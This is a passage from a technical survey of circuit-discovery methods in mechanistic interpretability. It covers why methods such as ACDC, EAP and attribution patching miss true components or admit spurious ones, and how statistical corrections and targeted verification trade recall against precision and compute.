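The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. With 1,000 edges on IOI, the average number of edges by which two circuits differed fell by 90 for Edge Pruning, 22 for ACDC and 5 for EAP. Redundancy probably explains only part of the variation. In Bhaskar and colleagues' Edge Pruning runs, two circuits usually shared 50% to 70% of their combined edges. Two 1,000-edge circuits with that much overlap would differ by roughly 350 to 670 edges, so a reduction of 90 would be about an eighth to a quarter of the difference.

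### Where real networks depart from clean gates

In a real network, removing one input to an OR gate usually has a small effect instead of none, and an AND gate that has lost an input may still partly work. The theory also assumes that each gate feeds directly into the output. When there are other gates in between, the effects are harder to separate.

The sorting also depends on the threshold. If the denoising circuit is much smaller than the noising one, it leaves out weak ADDER edges, which then look like AND edges because they appear only in the noising circuit. If it is much larger, ADDER edges get sorted as OR edges. Chen and colleagues therefore give the two circuits the same number of edges, which keeps their measure of this error acceptably low but does not eliminate the error. The mix of gates also varied with the discovery method, so it can't simply be a property of the model. ACDC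 found similar numbers of all three types, while EAP and Edge Pruning found far fewer OR edges.

The labels seem to reflect real structure in the model. On IOI, the inputs to an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same function, such as detecting a repeated name, while the inputs to an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions. Removing two edges from an AND gate also did about as much damage as removing one, which the sorting procedure did not guarantee.

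The best-known backups don't fit the OR gate well. IOI's Backup Name Movers are active only when the ordinary Name Movers are disabled. A head that is inactive on both the clean and the corrupted prompt has nearly the same activation on each, so swapping the two activations has almost no effect in either direction. That would explain why the denoising sweep in the TransformerLens tutorial missed these heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for such backups by removing the main components and measuring how the importance of the others changes. The method requires an initial list of main components.

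*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) recounts that earlier work attributed part of the compensation that follows an ablation to layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before it enters each unit. If an ablation shrinks the stream, the rescaling enlarges everything left in it. The ablated component then seems less important than it was, even though there is no backup component for a method to find.

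It is unclear how common redundancy is. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied circuits for identifying whether a noun refers to something alive. For each of four models, the study removed the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 and ran EAP-IG again on what remained. The new circuits had a faithfulness near zero, so the test found no compact second circuit. It could not rule out redundancy spread over many edges. It would also miss a backup that shares an essential early component with the main circuit, because removing the main circuit disables both.

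### Components that work against the behaviour

Some components, such as IOI's two Negative Name Mover Heads, lower the score the method measures. ACDC recovered these heads only at very small thresholds when it used the KL divergence. Conmy and colleagues found that it did not recover them at any threshold when it used the logit difference.

ACDC can miss negative heads when it uses the logit difference as its metric, because it deletes any edge whose removal lowers the logit difference by less than τ. Removing a negative head raises the logit difference, so the head fails this test at any positive τ.

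The KL divergence is better because it rises with any departure from the model's predictions, including an improvement, but the rise may be small. Suppose the model gives the right name a probability of 49%, and deleting a negative head raises that name's logit by 0.44. Its probability becomes 60%, and if the other words' probabilities keep the same proportions, the divergence is 0.024. That is above the threshold of 0.00398 at which ACDC found the negative heads and below the 0.0575 at which it missed them. If ACDC has already deleted components that support the right name, deleting a negative head can bring the predictions closer to the model's. ACDC would then delete the head at any positive threshold.

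Conmy and colleagues tried two other tests with the logit difference. One kept an edge only if removing it moved the circuit's logit difference further from the model's by at least τ. This test was unstable. The logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 within a single run, compared with about 3.55 for the manual circuit. The other test kept an edge if removing it changed the logit difference by at least τ in either direction. In principle this should keep negative heads, but on IOI it recovered the manual circuit less well than the original logit-difference test did.

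Ranking methods can avoid missing heads because of their negative scores by using absolute values, but a negative head's score also depends on which other components are intact. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* notes that the Negative Name Movers have less effect once the Name Movers are ablated. A search that removes the Name Movers early may therefore underrate the heads that oppose them.

### Which missed components a lower threshold recovers

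Lowering the threshold recovers a missed component only if its score is still higher than the scores of most irrelevant components. It does not recover a component whose score is zero or whose removal the method counts as an improvement.

| Why the method missed the component | Does a lower threshold recover it? | What else can recover it |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated attention | Often, unless the estimate is close to zero | Recomputing the attention weights, or averaging gradients |
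| Direct and indirect effects nearly cancel in the estimate | Often, unless the estimate is close to zero | GradDrop |
| It matters on only a few prompts | Yes | Testing those prompts separately |
| It works against the behaviour, and the measure is KL divergence | Usually, if the threshold is very low | Ranking by absolute score |
| It works against the behaviour, and the measure is logit difference | No, in ACDC | KL divergence, or ranking by absolute score |
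| It is a redundant input to an OR gate, and the method uses noising | No | Adding denoising |
| It is one input to an AND gate, and the method uses denoising | No | Adding noising |
| It is a backup that stays idle on both prompts | No | Removing the main components first |

The results for the gates apply to idealized gates. When redundancy is only partial, each input has a small effect of its own, and a low enough threshold will include it. In GPT-2 small, however, a score that low is hard to distinguish from the scores of roughly 30,000 irrelevant edges.

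## Why spurious components get in

An irrelevant edge enters a circuit when something other than a role in the behaviour pushes its score past the threshold. A flexible search may combine edges that happen to give the right output, and a small or mixed set of prompts can distort the scores. Among 32,000 edges, some will also pass by chance. Measuring faithfulness often doesn't reveal these edges, because a large enough circuit can be faithful with almost any choice of edges.

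### Circuits in scrambled networks

Networks with random weights can contain subnetworks that perform real tasks, so a search may find a circuit even where the network has learned nothing. Conmy and colleagues checked for this by running ACDC, subnetwork probing and HISP on *reset networks*. They made these by permuting each layer's query, key and value matrices along the head dimension and shuffling the biases of any MLPs. This destroys the learned algorithm but preserves properties such as the average size of the activations in each layer.

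Each method then searched the reset network for a circuit whose predictions matched the original trained network's. No such circuit should exist, so a good match suggests that the method could also build circuits from irrelevant components in an ordinary network.

The main test used the induction task and a two-layer model with 305 edges. All three methods reached a much lower KL divergence in the trained network than in the reset one, so they respond to something the network has learned. But with zero ablation, HISP and subnetwork probing also lowered the divergence in the reset network, and subnetwork probing did so to some extent with corrupted activations. Conmy and colleagues concluded that these two methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

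Flexible search plausibly explains why subnetwork probing includes spurious components, since the method adjusts all its masks together to fit the target. This explanation is less convincing for HISP, which only ranks components and keeps those at the top. Zero ablation may contribute. A scrambled network may make confident wrong predictions, and zeroing the components responsible would lower the divergence even if the remaining components couldn't perform induction.

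In related runs on IOI, the methods optimised the logit difference instead. Some circuits reached a difference above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model, although no circuit with many edges did. A search that rewards a high score can evidently find combinations of components that behave very differently from the model.

### Noise from the sample of prompts

Discovery methods usually average each edge's score over a sample of prompts, so the score depends on which prompts are sampled. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured how much an edge's effect varies between prompts by patching the edges of GPT-2 small one at a time on each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean. When the effects were estimated with EAP instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

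Averaging over n prompts divides the standard deviation by √n. Suppose an edge's score has a true average of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and the threshold for inclusion is 0.05. Over 100 prompts, the average has a standard error of 0.01, so the edge passes in about one sample in six. If thousands of edges lie just below the threshold, hundreds of them will pass in every sample.

To see how this affects whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, sampling with replacement (a *bootstrap*), and ran EAP-IG on each. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between two circuits (shared edges divided by the edges in either) was 0.561. If two circuits of equal size overlap this much, 28% of the edges in each are absent from the other. Some of those edges are presumably spurious, while others are true edges that one of the circuits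 missed. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8, the level at which 11% of the edges in each would be absent from the other.

The study may make circuit discovery look less stable than it is at its best, because some of its circuits were very small and unfaithful. On IOI, seven versions of the method gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges in an instruction-tuned Llama model, and each circuit's prediction differed from the model's on at least 69% of prompts. Replacing one edge in a six-edge circuit reduces its overlap with the original to 5/7, or 0.71.

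A better scoring formula can remove some of the instability. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose CEAP, which replaces EAP-IG's average gradient with a step-by-step calculation:

score = Σ (gradient at step k) · (change in activation during step k)

Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in two steps, by 0.9 while the gradient is 1 and then by 0.1 while the gradient is 5. CEAP gives a score of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. EAP-IG gives 1 × 3 = 3 because it weights both gradients equally, even though the activation changed by only 0.1 in the second step.

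Wu and colleagues prove that when a function is a sum of separate branches, CEAP's underlying score always ranks the branches by the size of their true patching effects. EAP-IG's may not, so it can rank a less important edge above a more important one even without sampling noise. In tests on four models, CEAP's circuits from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and the two methods' circuits were similarly faithful. But overlap between samples doesn't show that a circuit is correct, because a biased score can select the same spurious edge every time.

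### Prompts that use different circuits

Adding prompts reduces sampling noise, but it doesn't help if the model handles some prompts differently from others. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts came from several sentence templates, and their circuits fell into two groups that shared many edges within each group but almost none across groups. Méloux and colleagues found less sensitivity to wording. When they paraphrased prompts, the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.799. However, they did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts, and their circuits came from scores averaged over many prompts.

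If a dataset mixes prompts that use different circuits, a method may return those circuits combined, so some edges will be spurious for any given prompt. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* demonstrates this by mixing two tasks. One dataset for Llama-3.1-8B was half addition and half entity binding, in which the model must recall which object is in which box. The study compared the resulting circuit with circuits found on each task alone. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges.

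| Edges of the mixed circuit | Share |
|---|---|
| In both single-task circuits | 28% |
| Only in the addition circuit | 15% |
| Only in the entity-binding circuit | 55% |
| In neither | 2% |

The addition circuit lacked 57% of the mixed circuit's edges, yet both circuits had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition. Many of the addition circuit's edges were probably unnecessary too, because the mixed circuit contained only 43% of them.

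The same can happen within a single task. The study made seven versions of IOI, which differed, for example, in the number of people, the order of the names and whether the sentence was active or passive. It then tested whether a circuit found on one version worked on another. A transfer failed if the circuit was less faithful on the second version than that version's own circuit, by more than the sampling noise.

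| Model | Works in both directions | Works in one direction | Works in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 14 | 4 |

A failed transfer is direct evidence only that the circuit lacks something the second version needs. When transfer works in one direction, the more general circuit may contain the other circuit's mechanism plus extra edges, which would be spurious for the simpler version. The edge lists differ less than the failures might suggest, with a median overlap across the study's four tasks of 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions and 0.54 for pairs that worked in both.

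Using a circuit on the wrong kind of prompt can have the opposite of the intended effect. In one case, Wu and colleagues found a circuit on one prompt and patched it on another to encourage plural verbs, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

One remedy is to sort the prompts by their edge scores and find a circuit for each group. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* tried this on pairs of versions from all its tasks. The sorting largely separated the versions in the seven pairs where transfer had failed in both directions. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

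The number of groups also depends on a cut-off. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, scored the edges of Gemma-2-2B on 64 kinds of addition problem, defined by the number of digits in each operand. Sun found about five families when linking problems whose edge rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6, but only one when the cut-off was 0.4.

### Thousands of comparisons

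Even if all the prompts use the same circuit, testing every edge produces spurious finds. An edge's *p-value* is the probability that an edge with no effect would score at least as far from zero as it did. If researchers keep every edge with a p-value below 0.05, each edge with no effect has a 5% chance of getting in. Testing 32,000 edges with no effect would therefore produce about 1,600 spurious finds.

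*Family-wise error control* limits the probability of including even one spurious edge. Its simplest form, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. To keep the chance of including any spurious edge among 32,000 candidates to at most 5%, an edge is included only if its p-value is below 0.05/32,000, or about 0.0000016.

*False discovery rate control* instead limits the expected share of spurious edges among those found. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, works as follows for m edges and a tolerated share q:

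1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is no greater than q × k/m.
3. Keep the first k edges.

Both corrections reduce recall, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 1,041 of the 32,000 edges are true, as in the IOI reference circuit, and each true edge has an effect three times its standard error. If the scores are normally distributed, the expected results are:

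| Rule | Standard errors from zero needed to pass | True edges found | Spurious edges | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% level, uncorrected | 1.96 | 886 | 1,548 | 85% | 36% |
| False discovery rate of 5% | 3.45 | 340 | 17 | 33% | 95% |
| Family-wise error of 5% (Bonferroni) | 4.80 | 37 | 0.05 | 4% | Nearly 100% |

False discovery rate control finds nine times as many true edges as Bonferroni but also admits about 17 spurious ones. Using four times as many prompts would halve the standard errors, and even Bonferroni would then find 88% of the true edges. These calculations assume that the researcher fixes the number of prompts in advance, but anytime-valid intervals remain valid without a fixed number.

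Neither correction helps with systematic errors. If attribution patching consistently gives an irrelevant edge a score of 0.1, more prompts will only make that score look more certain. In a large network, few edges are likely to have an effect of exactly zero, so with enough prompts nearly all of them would become statistically significant. A significance test therefore needs a second threshold to exclude effects too small to matter.

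*Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits* (CVPR 2026) combines two such thresholds. One global threshold selects edges by their marginal contribution, and a second, based on a null hypothesis, controls family-wise errors. The method also normalises scores by their variance and preserves complete paths. The statistical threshold should be stricter than the global one when there are few prompts, and less strict when there are many. Family-wise control still greatly reduces recall when effects are weak, so the method seems best suited to cases where a single spurious edge would be a serious problem.

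### Random circuits as a baseline

A good faithfulness score is weak evidence about which edges matter if a random circuit of the same size would score as well. This is more likely for larger circuits. If a behaviour depends on ten particular edges, a random 50% of the model's edges will include all ten about 0.1% of the time, but a random 95% will include them about 60% of the time.

*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a program to remove edges from GPT-2 small, then applied it to seven behaviours it had not been trained on. The program returned circuits of 480 to 1,175 edges. Random subgraphs of the same size, used as a control, scored 0.00 on every behaviour, so the choice of edges mattered.

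A circuit can beat a random circuit and still contain many spurious edges. For a simple syllogism task, the first circuit had 1,175 edges and a faithfulness of 0.826. After a little more training on that task, the program found a circuit with only 290 edges and a faithfulness of 0.920, so most of the first circuit was probably unnecessary, even though it easily beat the random one.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) made the baseline harder by varying the size of the random circuits. Each one was built from random paths between input and output so that it would be connected. The manual IOI and Greater-Than circuits, which contain about 3% and 1% of GPT-2 small's edges, were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the edges. The docstring and induction circuits, from smaller models, were more faithful than random circuits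 with 30%.

They also found that removing any of the four circuits did significantly more harm than removing an equally large random circuit from the rest of the model. But when they ablated with corrupted activations, removing the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more harm than ablating the entire model. Damage alone is therefore a poor measure of a circuit's quality.

### Testing circuits edge by edge

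To look for unnecessary edges within a circuit, Shi and colleagues devised a minimality test. It compares each edge with edges that are probably irrelevant:

1. Remove one edge from the circuit and record the average absolute change in its task score over the prompts.
2. Restore that edge, then add a random path from input to output that contains at least one new edge.
3. Remove one of the new edges at random and record the change in the same way.
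4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to build a reference distribution. The study used 10,000 draws for IOI and Greater-Than and 1,000 for the other circuits.
5. Start from the hypothesis that the circuit's edge matters, meaning that its removal has a larger effect than more than 90% of the reference removals. Reject this hypothesis if the data make it sufficiently unlikely.
6. Apply a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges tested. If any edge still fails, the circuit is not minimal.

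For example, an edge passes if removing it has a larger effect than 9,900 of 10,000 reference removals, and fails if the effect is larger than only 6,000 of them. The null hypothesis is that each edge matters, so the Bonferroni correction makes it less likely that a necessary edge is called unnecessary. This protects recall, whereas correcting tests whose null hypothesis is "no effect" protects precision.

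Two further tests cover the circuit as a whole. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model each outperform the other on about half the prompts. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's scores are statistically independent of the full model's scores.

The study applied all three tests to six known circuits. The two circuits that were compiled from programs into transformers fitted the criteria well. The induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, and the docstring circuit passed only minimality. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits failed all three.

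Shi and colleagues then removed edges cumulatively, starting with those that had the smallest effects. They could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit and a fifth of the IOI circuit with little change in faithfulness. Both circuits are standard references, so a method that correctly leaves out these edges may have lower measured recall.

An edge that fails the minimality test has no more effect on the circuit's score than a typical edge from a random path, given the prompts and ablation used. This doesn't prove that the edge is spurious, because two edges that back each other up can both fail, and an edge may matter only on other kinds of prompt. Necessary edges may also fail if some of the random paths run through true components that the circuit missed, because the reference effects will then be too large.

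Passing is also weak evidence that an edge matters. In the docstring model, nearly all the reference effects were close to zero, so even edges with tiny effects passed. The researchers could still remove a few edges without reducing faithfulness.

Shi and colleagues suggest that the test could provide a principled value for ACDC's threshold τ. But the 90% cut-off is too loose for selecting edges from a whole model, because by construction about one in ten edges that behave like the reference edges would pass. Among the 30,959 edges of GPT-2 small outside the IOI reference circuit, that would be roughly 3,100 spurious edges, three times the number in the circuit.

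## How the cost of checking moves the threshold

A researcher who can patch a doubtful component directly needs an estimate only to decide whether the component is worth checking, not whether it belongs in the circuit. The less time and compute a check takes, the lower the threshold for making one should be.

### A decision rule

The rule below is an illustration, not a published method. It considers one candidate at a time and needs four numbers:

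- p, the probability that the candidate is a true component;
- M, the cost of missing it if it is true;
- S, the cost of including it if it is spurious;
- c, the cost of an exact check, which the rule assumes is always right.

On average, leaving the candidate out costs pM, including it unchecked costs (1 − p)S, and checking it costs c. If checks are impossible, including the candidate is the cheaper choice when

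p > S / (S + M).

If checks are possible, the researcher should leave out candidates with p below c/M, include those with p above 1 − c/S without checking, and check everything in between.

Suppose M is 20 and S is 5. Without checks, the cut-off is 5/25, or 0.20. If a check costs 1, the lower cut-off falls to 0.05. A candidate with a p of 0.10 is then worth checking, because leaving it out costs 2 on average, including it costs 4.5, and checking it costs 1.

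| Cost of a check | Leave out below | Include unchecked above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5, or no checks | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The two cut-offs meet when c equals MS/(M + S), which is 4 here. The most doubtful candidate has a p of 0.20, and either guess about it has an expected cost of 4. If checking costs 5, it is therefore never worthwhile, and the cut-off of 0.20 applies again.

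The effect on a whole circuit depends on how many candidates lie in each range. Suppose a method has scored 31,300 edges, and the researcher knows what fraction of edges at each score level are true.

| Score | Edges | Share that are true | Without checks | With checks at a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 100 | 90% | Include | Include |
| High | 200 | 40% | Include | Check |
| Middling | 1,000 | 10% | Leave out | Check |
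| Near zero | 30,000 | 0.5% | Leave out | Leave out |

Without checks, the researcher finds 170 of the 420 true edges and includes 130 spurious ones, for a recall of 40% and a precision of 57%. With 1,200 checks, the researcher finds 270 true edges and includes 10 spurious ones, which raises recall to 64% and precision to 96%. The total cost, including the checks, falls from 5,650 to 4,250.

All 150 edges still missing have scores near zero. Finding them would take 30,000 checks and avoid a total miss cost of 3,000, so it would be worthwhile only if each check cost less than 0.1.

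Real costs and probabilities are harder to pin down. A researcher could estimate p by patching a sample of components at each score level. The compute needed for a check is easier to work out. Each prompt pair takes one forward pass, so checking a component on 120 pairs takes 120 times as much compute as checking it on one.

### Counting forward passes

Kramár and colleagues argue that false positives are usually a minor problem in a search that includes verification, because the checks reveal them. False negatives stay hidden unless the researcher checks everything, which the estimates are meant to make unnecessary.

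They therefore compare methods by the *cost of verified recall*, the number of forward passes needed to find and verify the K components with the largest true effects. This includes the passes used to make the estimates, plus one check for each component, in order of estimated effect, until all K are found.

Suppose K is 10, and the estimates rank nine of the ten components in the first nine places and the last one 400th. Attribution patching takes about as much compute as four forward passes, so finding all ten takes 404 passes, though the first nine take only 13. A researcher with no estimates, who patched 120,000 components in random order, would need about 109,000 passes on average to find all ten.

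Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with such a random search and with three methods that patch many components at once:

- *Subsampling* patches random sets. It estimates a component's effect by comparing the sets that contain it with the sets that don't.
- *Blocks* divides the components into fixed groups, patches each group, and then checks the members of the groups with the largest effects.
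- *Hierarchical* search puts small groups inside larger ones. If only one of 120,000 components had any effect, splitting each group into three would find it in about 33 passes.

All three assume that the effects of the components in a set roughly add up, so a set whose components have opposite effects can look unimportant.

The tests covered Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching found the important components with less compute than the other methods, and the attention fix and GradDrop improved it further. On two individual prompt pairs in Pythia-12B, the researchers also lowered the target from 100% to 90% recall. This showed that the corrected estimates still ranked only a small minority of components far too low. Reaching 90% recall can therefore take little compute even when finding the last few components takes a lot.

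The advantage was only somewhat smaller when the two prompts were unrelated passages of text. The corrected estimates were notably worse on IOI when the researchers measured the true effects by denoising instead of noising, and they could not satisfactorily explain why.

A better estimate must also improve the ranking enough to justify the extra compute. In a model with 24 layers, GradDrop's extra backward passes take about as much compute as 48 forward passes, although reusing intermediate results can roughly halve that. This is worthwhile if it moves a single important neuron from 5,000th place to 50th, but not for someone who wants the top ten components and already has them near the top of the list.

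### Bounding what remains unchecked

The cost of verified recall is a way to compare methods when the true effects are already known. In an ordinary search, the researcher doesn't know whether the next important component is one check away or 10,000. Kramár and colleagues address this with a test that limits how large an effect the unchecked components could still have:

1. Choose a random set of components, including each one with a small probability q, and pick a prompt pair at random.
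2. Patch the whole set and record the change in the model's output.
3. Repeat this many times. For each unchecked component, subtract the average change for sets without it from the average change for sets with it.
4. For a trial limit θ, use a one-sided t-test to calculate how likely the data would be if that component's effect were at least θ.
5. Take the highest of these p-values over all the unchecked components, and find the smallest θ for which it is still below the chosen level, such as 1%.

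Suppose sets containing a certain neuron have an average effect of 0.30, the other sets average 0.28, and the standard error of the difference is 0.02. The neuron's estimated effect is the difference, 0.02. At 99% confidence, the upper limit on that effect is about 0.02 + 2.33 × 0.02, or 0.067. The limit for the whole group is the highest limit among its members.

This test needs no Bonferroni correction, even with thousands of components. Its null hypothesis is that at least one unchecked component has an effect of θ or more. Rejecting it requires ruling out an effect that large for each unchecked component separately, which is already a strict standard.

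In one trial, the researchers applied the test to all components except the 1,024 with the highest estimates. For a single prompt pair where one large effect remained, the bound settled near that effect fairly early, whereas for a set of prompt pairs with no large effect remaining, it kept falling with more samples.

The subsampling test needs far fewer forward passes than exhaustive checking when there are many prompts. Exhaustively checking each of 1,024 components on 120 prompt pairs takes 122,880 forward passes. Subsampling draws a new pair for each set, so it averages over prompts as it goes. On a single pair, the difference is smaller.

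The bound relies on the averages being roughly normally distributed and the effects in a set being nearly additive. If components interact in pairs, the estimate for each one is off by q times the sum of its interactions with the others. Kramár and colleagues used q values of 0.01 and 0.03, which would give errors of 0.05 and 0.15 for a component whose interactions sum to 5.

They recommend the test mainly to people worried about missed components. Someone who isn't can skip it, and someone who can also tolerate spurious components may be able to skip verification altogether. The decision rule is consistent with skipping verification in the second case. If S falls from 5 to 1 while M stays at 20, a check is worth running only if it costs less than 0.95.

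### Which error is worse

When researchers verify candidates, Nanda's view that false negatives matter far more than false positives does not require a missed component to do more damage than a spurious one. The lower cut-off is c/M, which does not depend on S, because a spurious candidate that gets checked wastes only the effort of the check.

CircuitLasso has no such safeguard because it returns a finished circuit without patching anything. Its penalty removes weak connections, whether they are genuine or come from components left out of the analysis. Yin and colleagues describe the result as a conservative map of the strongest dependencies. Under the rule, a final circuit that will not be checked needs the cut-off S/(S + M), which rises with the harm a spurious edge does.

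Reversing the costs, so that a miss costs 5 and a spurious edge 20, shows how much depends on whether checks are possible.

| Costs | Cut-off without checks | Lowest p worth a check, if a check costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Miss 20, spurious 5 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Miss 5, spurious 20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

In the second case, the researcher should leave an edge with a p of 0.50 out of an unchecked circuit, but should check it if possible. So when checks take little effort, even someone who thinks a spurious edge does four times as much harm as a missed edge should set a fairly loose threshold for a first pass.

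Spurious candidates still matter in a search with verification, because each check takes some compute. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that a method which overestimates many effects slows verification and, when compute is limited, can cause misses. If a researcher has enough compute for 1,000 checks and 900 irrelevant components have inflated scores, a true component that would have ranked 200th may drop to 1,100th and never be checked.

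A check can also take far more compute than a forward pass. Yin and colleagues designed CircuitLasso partly for *sparse autoencoder features*, directions in a model's activations that often correspond to a recognisable concept. In their GPT-2 small example, each layer has more than 29,000 of these features, so two neighbouring layers have over 840 million possible connections, which makes patching each one impractical.

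In another experiment, they trained a classifier to predict people's professions from their biographies, using data in which profession and gender were linked. They then ranked the features by their influence on the prediction, picked out by hand those related to gender, and set them to zero. They selected 41 features for Pythia-70M, 55 for Gemma-2-2B and 59 for Gemma-2-9B. The reported running times exclude the work of interpreting these features. Each spurious feature on such a list takes a person time to check, while a missed gender feature leaves part of the bias in place.

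Pythia-70M's accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 61.9% to 90.5% after the gender features were removed, and the lowest accuracy for any group rose from 24.4% to 75.8%. The list of features was evidently complete enough to be useful, though the result does not show how many gender features it missed.

### Checking where estimates are unreliable

Patching the components with the largest estimates is a natural way to spend a budget, but some large estimates are already accurate and some small ones are badly wrong. Zhang and Wang propose a *reliability score* to tell them apart. If δ is the change in a component's activation and H the matrix of second derivatives, as in their second-order correction, the score is

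reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |estimated effect|).

The score is the size of the second-order correction divided by the size of the original estimate. Despite the name, a high score means the estimate is unreliable. A score of 0.1 suggests an error of about 10% of the estimate, and a score of 1 suggests an error as large as the estimate itself.

Zhang and Wang's procedure estimates every effect by attribution patching, flags the components whose score exceeds a cut-off, and applies the second-order correction only to those components. At a cut-off of 0.3, it flagged only a small part of each model in a set of three.

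| Model | Components flagged | Reduction in median error |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 7.0% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.9% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19.0% | 30.1% |

These reductions are modest compared with those from correcting every attention head, which cut the error by 72% in Pythia-410M and by about 90% in the other two models. A lower cut-off can recover more of the benefit. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a cut-off of 0.1 gave 97% of the full correction's gain using what Zhang and Wang report as 28% of the computation.

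It is unclear how much computation this saves, because the score contains the same term, δᵀHδ, as the correction. Anyone who has calculated the score for a component already has what is needed to correct it. The score seems more useful for deciding which components should get a method that takes more computation, such as a correction made in several small steps or an exact check.

The score is also a rough guide. On another sample from Pythia-410M, of 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 40% of the estimates instead of 7%. It caught 89% of those with an error above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had an error that large. About 920 of the 1,440 flagged estimates were therefore false alarms, and the cut-off missed about 60 estimates with an error above 50%. The score worked much better once Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest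 true effects.

A small estimate makes the denominator small, so an irrelevant component can easily have a high score. Zhang and Wang treat the score as infinite when the estimate is exactly zero and recommend looking at absolute errors in such cases. A useful check when choosing a circuit is whether the error could move a component across the threshold. The next table applies this check with an effect threshold of 0.3. The first row is head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, whose effect on IOI attribution patching badly underestimates, and the other rows are invented.

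| Component | Estimated effect | Reliability score | Estimate plus or minus the correction | Worth a check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 11, layer 4 | 0.174 | 1.32 | −0.06 to 0.40 | Yes |
| Strong but uncertain | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 to 1.35 | No, it passes either way |
| Weak and uncertain | 0.02 | 3.00 | −0.04 to 0.08 | No, it fails either way |
| Just below, but reliable | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.23 to 0.28 | No, it fails either way |

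A cut-off of 0.3 on the reliability score would flag the first three, but only the first needs a check. Even this range can miss the true effect, which for the head is 0.765, well outside it. A cautious researcher would widen the range and accept some unnecessary checks.

### Using a few checks to correct the rest

Checking a component settles its status and shows how far off its estimate was. If other estimates are wrong in a similar way, the same measurement can improve them too. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (October 2026) builds a method called GUIDED-AP on this idea.

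For each prompt and layer, the main version makes 256 exact measurements. In Gemma-2-9B, a layer has 14,336 MLP neurons, so it patches fewer than 2% of them:

1. Estimate every neuron's effect by attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of the estimate and divide them into eight equal groups.
3. Patch eight neurons from each group, 64 in all, and record the true effect minus the estimate.
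4. Take the median of these 64 errors and add it to the estimate of every neuron that remains unpatched.
5. Use the other 192 measurements to patch the neurons with the largest estimates.

Suppose five neurons in the sample have errors of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90. The median error is 0.03, so an unpatched neuron's estimate of 0.10 is corrected to 0.13. Adding the mean error, 0.204, would make most estimates worse because the one extreme error inflates it.

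The researchers compared GUIDED-AP with spending the same running time on patching the neurons with the largest estimates. On 100 prompts per task in Gemma-2-9B, GUIDED-AP's average error was 17% lower for IOI, 26% lower for recalling facts and 20% lower for subject–verb agreement. In Qwen3-32B, a larger model, its error was 14% to 18% lower.

The sample has to represent the whole layer. When the researchers instead patched the 256 neurons with the largest estimates and used the median of those errors as the correction, the average error nearly doubled for IOI in Gemma-2-9B and rose by 80% for subject–verb agreement. Large estimates tend to have unusual errors, which makes them worth verifying but means their errors are a poor guide to those of other neurons.

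The decision rule assumes that a check is informative only about the component it tests, so it undervalues checking a small representative sample. Patching a neuron from the lowest group can be worthwhile even if its p is far below c/M, because the result can reveal something about thousands of other neurons.

The smaller errors did not help find more of the important neurons. GUIDED-AP and ordinary verification both recalled nearly all of the ten largest effects. The correction should not be expected to improve a ranking much, because adding the same amount to every unpatched estimate leaves their order unchanged, unless the method ranks by absolute size and the estimates have different signs. The correction matters more when the threshold is a fixed effect size, since one shift can then move many components across it.

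How much time GUIDED-AP saves depends on the accuracy required. To bring the total error on IOI below 1% of the total effect, ordinary verification needed 2,416 checks and 16.4 seconds per layer, while GUIDED-AP took 2.1 seconds. For subject–verb agreement, ordinary verification reached the same target with 32 checks in 0.4 seconds, faster than GUIDED-AP's 1.3. On factual recall, GUIDED-AP missed the target with an error of 1.2%.

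Zhang and Wang also worked on the study, which includes a comparison with their second-order correction. The comparison results are for IOI on a smaller set of 30 prompts.

| Method | Error as a share of total effect | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching alone | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Patching the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| GUIDED-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
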